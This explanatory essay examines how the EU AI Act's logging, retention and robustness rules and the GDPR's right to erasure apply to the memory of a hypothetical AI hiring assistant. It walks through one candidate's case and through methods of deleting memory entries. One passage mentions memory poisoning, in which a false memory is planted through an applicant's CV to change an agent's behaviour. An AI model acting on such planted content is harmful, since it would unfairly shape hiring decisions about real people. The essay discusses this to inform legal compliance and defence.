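The AI Act has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III systems are those with sensitive uses listed in that annex, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. Annex I systems are products covered by the laws listed in that annex, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or safety components of those products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for both groups. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The Omnibus did not change the Act's core requirements (National Law Review, *EU AI Act Readiness*).

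Annex III doesn't list selling medicines, so the agent that ordered the amoxicillin probably falls outside these rules unless its allergy checks make it a medical device. The rules do cover a hiring assistant. They would still apply if a manager made the final decision, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarizes. Under the draft, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a separate memory manager that supplies old assessments to a hiring agent would probably be part of the hiring system.

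Suppose a software company launches a hiring assistant in January 2028, and the pharmacy chain uses it to fill jobs in its branches. In the Act's terms, the company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The assistant scores each candidate from 1 to 5 on four criteria and stores the scores in its memory.

| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February | The assistant stores: "Marta Silva, Hill Street: experience 2, reliability 3, customer contact 2, teamwork 4." |
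| 3 April | The provider changes the consolidation rule. Until now the software merged only entries about the same candidate; from now on it also draws lessons from many candidates. |
| 12 June | The provider replaces the embedding model. |
| 20 September | Silva applies again. The assistant retrieves her old scores and a new lesson, "Applicants with little experience are weak with customers," and leaves her off the shortlist. |

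### Whether the changes need a log entry

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logging function must be able to record events relevant to identifying situations that may lead to a risk or a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after launch, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

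Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. Their logs must record which database the system checked its input against. A hiring assistant also checks candidates against a database when it uses its memory, but Article 12 lists no minimum contents for its logs.

The text therefore doesn't name any of the three changes in Silva's case. The system must be able to log them only if they are relevant to one of the purposes.

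| Change | For a log entry | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Storing Silva's scores | They became an input to the September decision | Storing them decided nothing; a log of the September retrieval is enough |
| New consolidation rule | It may be a substantial modification, which Article 12 mentions by name | It is a change to the product and belongs in the technical documentation |
| New embedding model | It changes which old assessments the assistant finds, which may create a risk | It changes no stored text, and it too belongs in the documentation |

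The arguments for logging seem stronger in all three cases. A log of the September retrieval would contain Silva's scores, but not what wrote them or on what basis. The Act requires providers to describe relevant changes in the technical documentation and to keep it for ten years. But that documentation describes the product, so it wouldn't show whether the April update had reached the pharmacy chain before a particular candidate was assessed.

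Some commentary on Article 12 also goes further than its wording. The aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* translates the Article into engineering practices, including unique version identifiers for training and reference data. If the memory store counts as reference data, each assessment would have to name the memory version it used. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for work that people and AI systems share, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. In Silva's case, the usual logs might not show whether anyone at Hill Street had looked at the February scores before they became a memory.

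### Six months of logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

A provider that kept every log for exactly six months could delete the February log on 14 August, five weeks before the scores in it counted against Silva a second time. The Act gives no formula for an "appropriate" period, but because a memory entry can influence decisions for years, the period should arguably last as long as the assistant can retrieve the entry.

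Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days and Google keeps deleted entries for 48 hours, both far short of the six-month minimum. A provider that used either service's version history as its log would have to export the records regularly.

### Feedback loops and planted memories

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Developers of systems that continue to learn after launch must also reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Silva's scores closely fit this description because they were output in February and used as input in September.

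However, the Act doesn't define "continue to learn". It seems more natural to count taking notes as learning, because the notes change what the assistant does later, which is the risk the rule addresses. But the provider might argue that it isn't learning, because the assistant's language model stays the same.

Article 15 probably requires providers to protect agents against planted memories, such as a false one introduced through an applicant's CV. Such a memory isn't strictly training data, so it may fall outside the Article's description of data poisoning as an attack on training data. But the same paragraph also covers inputs designed to make a model err, and it requires resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's behaviour. The Article doesn't mention recording where a memory came from.

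### What counts as a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. After such a change, the system needs a new assessment. If the pharmacy chain made the change itself, Article 25 would make it the provider, with all of a provider's duties. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

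Storing Silva's scores is therefore not a substantial modification, because the assistant was built to store scores. The new consolidation rule is the most likely of the three to be one. The intended purpose is still hiring, but since April the assistant has judged applicants partly by what it concluded about other people, which could introduce a bias that the initial assessment didn't test for. If the provider had described and tested the rule before launch and only switched it on in April, it would probably not be a substantial modification.

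The new embedding model is harder to classify. A provider may well plan for model replacements, set accuracy limits and repeat its tests each time. But Zhao and colleagues found that even a correct replacement can change the search results considerably. The replacement could affect compliance if the assistant no longer reached the accuracy stated in its instructions for use. To find out, the provider would have to compare results from before and after the switch.

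There was no official guidance on these questions in mid-2026. The EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June paper from the regulation think tank CERRE. One of the paper's examples is a high-risk system for personnel decisions.

The classification may matter even more for older systems. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recital of the original Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. If the provider had launched the hiring assistant in September 2027, the rule change of 3 April 2028 could have brought it under the Act. Before that change, Article 12 would not have required the provider to be able to log it.

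### The logging standards

Technical standards could make the requirements more precise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a finished European standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding requirements. In October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, became the first standard under the AI Act to be referenced in the Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported.

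Two standards for logging AI systems, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, are still in preparation. The European standard builds on the international one and relates it to Article 12. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. In mid-November, *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, still listed the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. The two European texts are planned for publication on 14 June and 30 May 2027, which would leave providers of hiring systems about six months.

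Under ISO/IEC's November 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), providers choose which events to log according to risk. The draft's triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, users' requests, signs of bias, model drift and human interventions. Writing to memory is not a separate trigger, but the draft mentions "acquisition and utilization of stored or external data" as a possible source of information to log, which would cover retrieving Silva's scores. Logging *can* also include checks for tampering, and each organization has to identify its own integrity requirements. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft reserves long-term retention for logs that law or regulation requires.

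The European draft of May 2026, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is more useful for memory. It defines an event as any change of state, including expected changes that fail to happen. That would cover a nightly merge, as well as a failure to compute a new embedding after an edit. The draft also has a separate clause on events that may indicate substantial modifications. If the possible harm is irreversible, providers must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For a memory that keeps a person out of work, that could be much longer than six months.

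The draft also explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was working like the version put on the market. Verifying this for the decision of 20 September would require knowing which consolidation rule and which embedding model were in use. If this explanation is kept in a published standard that is cited in the Official Journal, it will be the best legal argument for logging both.

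### A request to forget

In October 2028, Silva asks the pharmacy chain to erase everything about her from the assistant's memory. Article 17 of the GDPR requires organizations to erase personal data without undue delay in certain cases, such as when they no longer need the data for its original purpose. They may keep data that they need to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims.

The log contains a copy of her scores. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for legal obligations, which the chain might cite to refuse erasure because the AI Act requires logs. But the AI Act's retention period applies only where data protection law doesn't provide otherwise, so each law makes an exception for the other. A reasonable compromise would be to erase the memory entry at once, so that the assistant can't use it again, and to keep only the necessary log data for the rest of the retention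 period. By October, the six-month minimum for the February log has passed, so the chain would have to justify keeping it longer.

Silva may want the evidence kept if she plans to claim discrimination. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, she can in some cases ask the chain to restrict its use of the data instead of erasing it. The chain could then move her entry to an archive that the assistant can't search.

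Ding and colleagues regard the conflict between append-only histories and erasure as unresolved. They describe forgetting in agent memory as an edit to retrieval rather than an erasure, because the agent stops finding the entry but the text still exists. The chain supports several methods that go further, but none of them removes everything.

| Method | What remains | How it might still reveal something about Silva |
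|---|---|---|
| Tombstone | An identifier, the date and perhaps the reason | The identifier may contain her name, or she may have been the only candidate that day |
| Redaction of the text | The writer, the time and the kind of change | The writer may be a session whose transcript contains her scores |
| Erasing the text but keeping its hash | The hash | Someone may guess the text and check the guess |
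| Destroying the key to encrypted text | The encrypted text and its metadata | Someone may have kept a copy of the key |

Anthropic's hosted service uses redaction, and PAMSPEC requires tombstones.

### Guessing a hash and destroying a key

Silva's scores are even easier to guess from a hash than Anna Keller's date of birth. Anyone who knows Silva's name, the branch and the format of the entry has to try only 5⁴ = 625 combinations.

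The software can prevent this by adding a random 128-bit number to the text before hashing it, storing the number with the text and erasing both together. A guesser would then have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ numbers for each combination of scores. This protection fails if the log keeps the random number beside the hash. An auditor who legitimately holds a copy of the text and the number can still check them against the hash.

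The software can also erase Silva's entry by deleting an encryption key. It first encrypts the entry with a key used for no other entry, writes only the encrypted text to the log and stores the key elsewhere. In a small example, the software adds the key 7, 1, 9, 5 to her scores 2, 3, 2, 4 digit by digit and drops the tens, which gives 9, 4, 1, 9. Without the key, nobody can tell whether the scores were 2, 3, 2, 4 or 5, 5, 5, 5, because the key 4, 9, 6, 4 would turn 5, 5, 5, 5 into the same digits. Real encryption uses one fairly short key for texts of any length, so its security depends on there being too many possible keys to try in practice.

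This helps auditors because erasing one person's data doesn't change the log. If the log's hashes cover the encrypted text, an old Merkle root still matches after the erasure.

Article 17 doesn't mention encryption, so whether destroying a key counts as erasure is open to interpretation. One argument that it does is that the GDPR treats data as personal only if someone could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use, and without the key there may be no such means. The argument against is that the encrypted text remains, and someone could read it again if they found a forgotten backup of the key or a weakness in the encryption. The chain would need to be able to show that it had destroyed every copy of the key.

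Erasure by destroying keys is also difficult for consolidated memories. The lesson about inexperienced applicants may draw on twelve people. If the software encrypts it with Silva's key, destroying that key at her request erases the lesson for everyone, but if it uses a shared key, the lesson remains readable after her key is destroyed. Either way, the assistant has to be able to read the lesson, so a readable copy exists somewhere as long as the lesson is in use.

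### Traces in summaries and embeddings

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), a paper from the personnel software maker Workday, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much remains after deletion. They hid made-up secret codes in old conversations, let an agent store them as raw text or summaries, deleted them in different ways and then tried to get the agent to reveal them. The table gives the percentage of secrets they could still recover, from tests on 50 conversation histories.

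| Deletion | Gemma 3 12B, raw text | Gemma 3 12B, key facts | Gemma 3 12B, one-sentence summaries | GPT-4o-mini, raw text | GPT-4o-mini, key facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 21 | 19 | 70 | 20 |
| Original text only | 0 | 21 | 19 | 0 | 22 |
| Original text and summaries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's main finding is that deleting only the original text leaves secrets recoverable from summaries in about 20% of cases. The first two rows show that the summaries revealed only about 20% of the secrets before any deletion, and that deleting the original made no real difference to those, so the figure isn't the share of deletions that failed. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned text, removing the affected passages, and replacing the secret with a marker each reduced recovery to zero. With only 50 histories, a true rate of up to about 7% would still be compatible with these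 zeros.

The residue could be larger for a hiring assistant, because a summary of Silva's interview would keep "weak with customers", while summaries tend to drop details like a random code. The test also counted only exact copies, so it would have missed a paraphrase. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave embeddings and caches for later work.

An embedding can reveal information about an entry even after the entry's text has been deleted. Someone who suspects what the entry said can embed their guess with the same model and compare the two embeddings. Guesses are easier to refine against an embedding than against a hash, because a nearly correct guess produces a very similar embedding but a completely different hash. The chain should therefore delete the embeddings of erased entries, including copies in the old search index kept from the June migration.

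To find all these copies, the chain needs the same lineage records that an auditor would want. If the lesson about inexperienced applicants lists the entries it was based on, the software can rebuild it without Silva's scores, provided it still has the other candidates' assessments. If the lesson lists no sources, an employee has to judge from its wording whether it contains any of her data.

Restoring an old copy of the memory can also undo an erasure. Ding and colleagues list properties that an agent's memory should preserve, including the spread of deletions to derived entries and the ability to trace a rollback. If an update goes wrong and the chain rolls the assistant's memory back in November to its state of 1 September, Silva's erased scores come back too. The software has to reapply every later erasure before the assistant resumes work. It can do so only if it has kept the identifiers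 of the erased entries, which is one good reason to leave tombstones.
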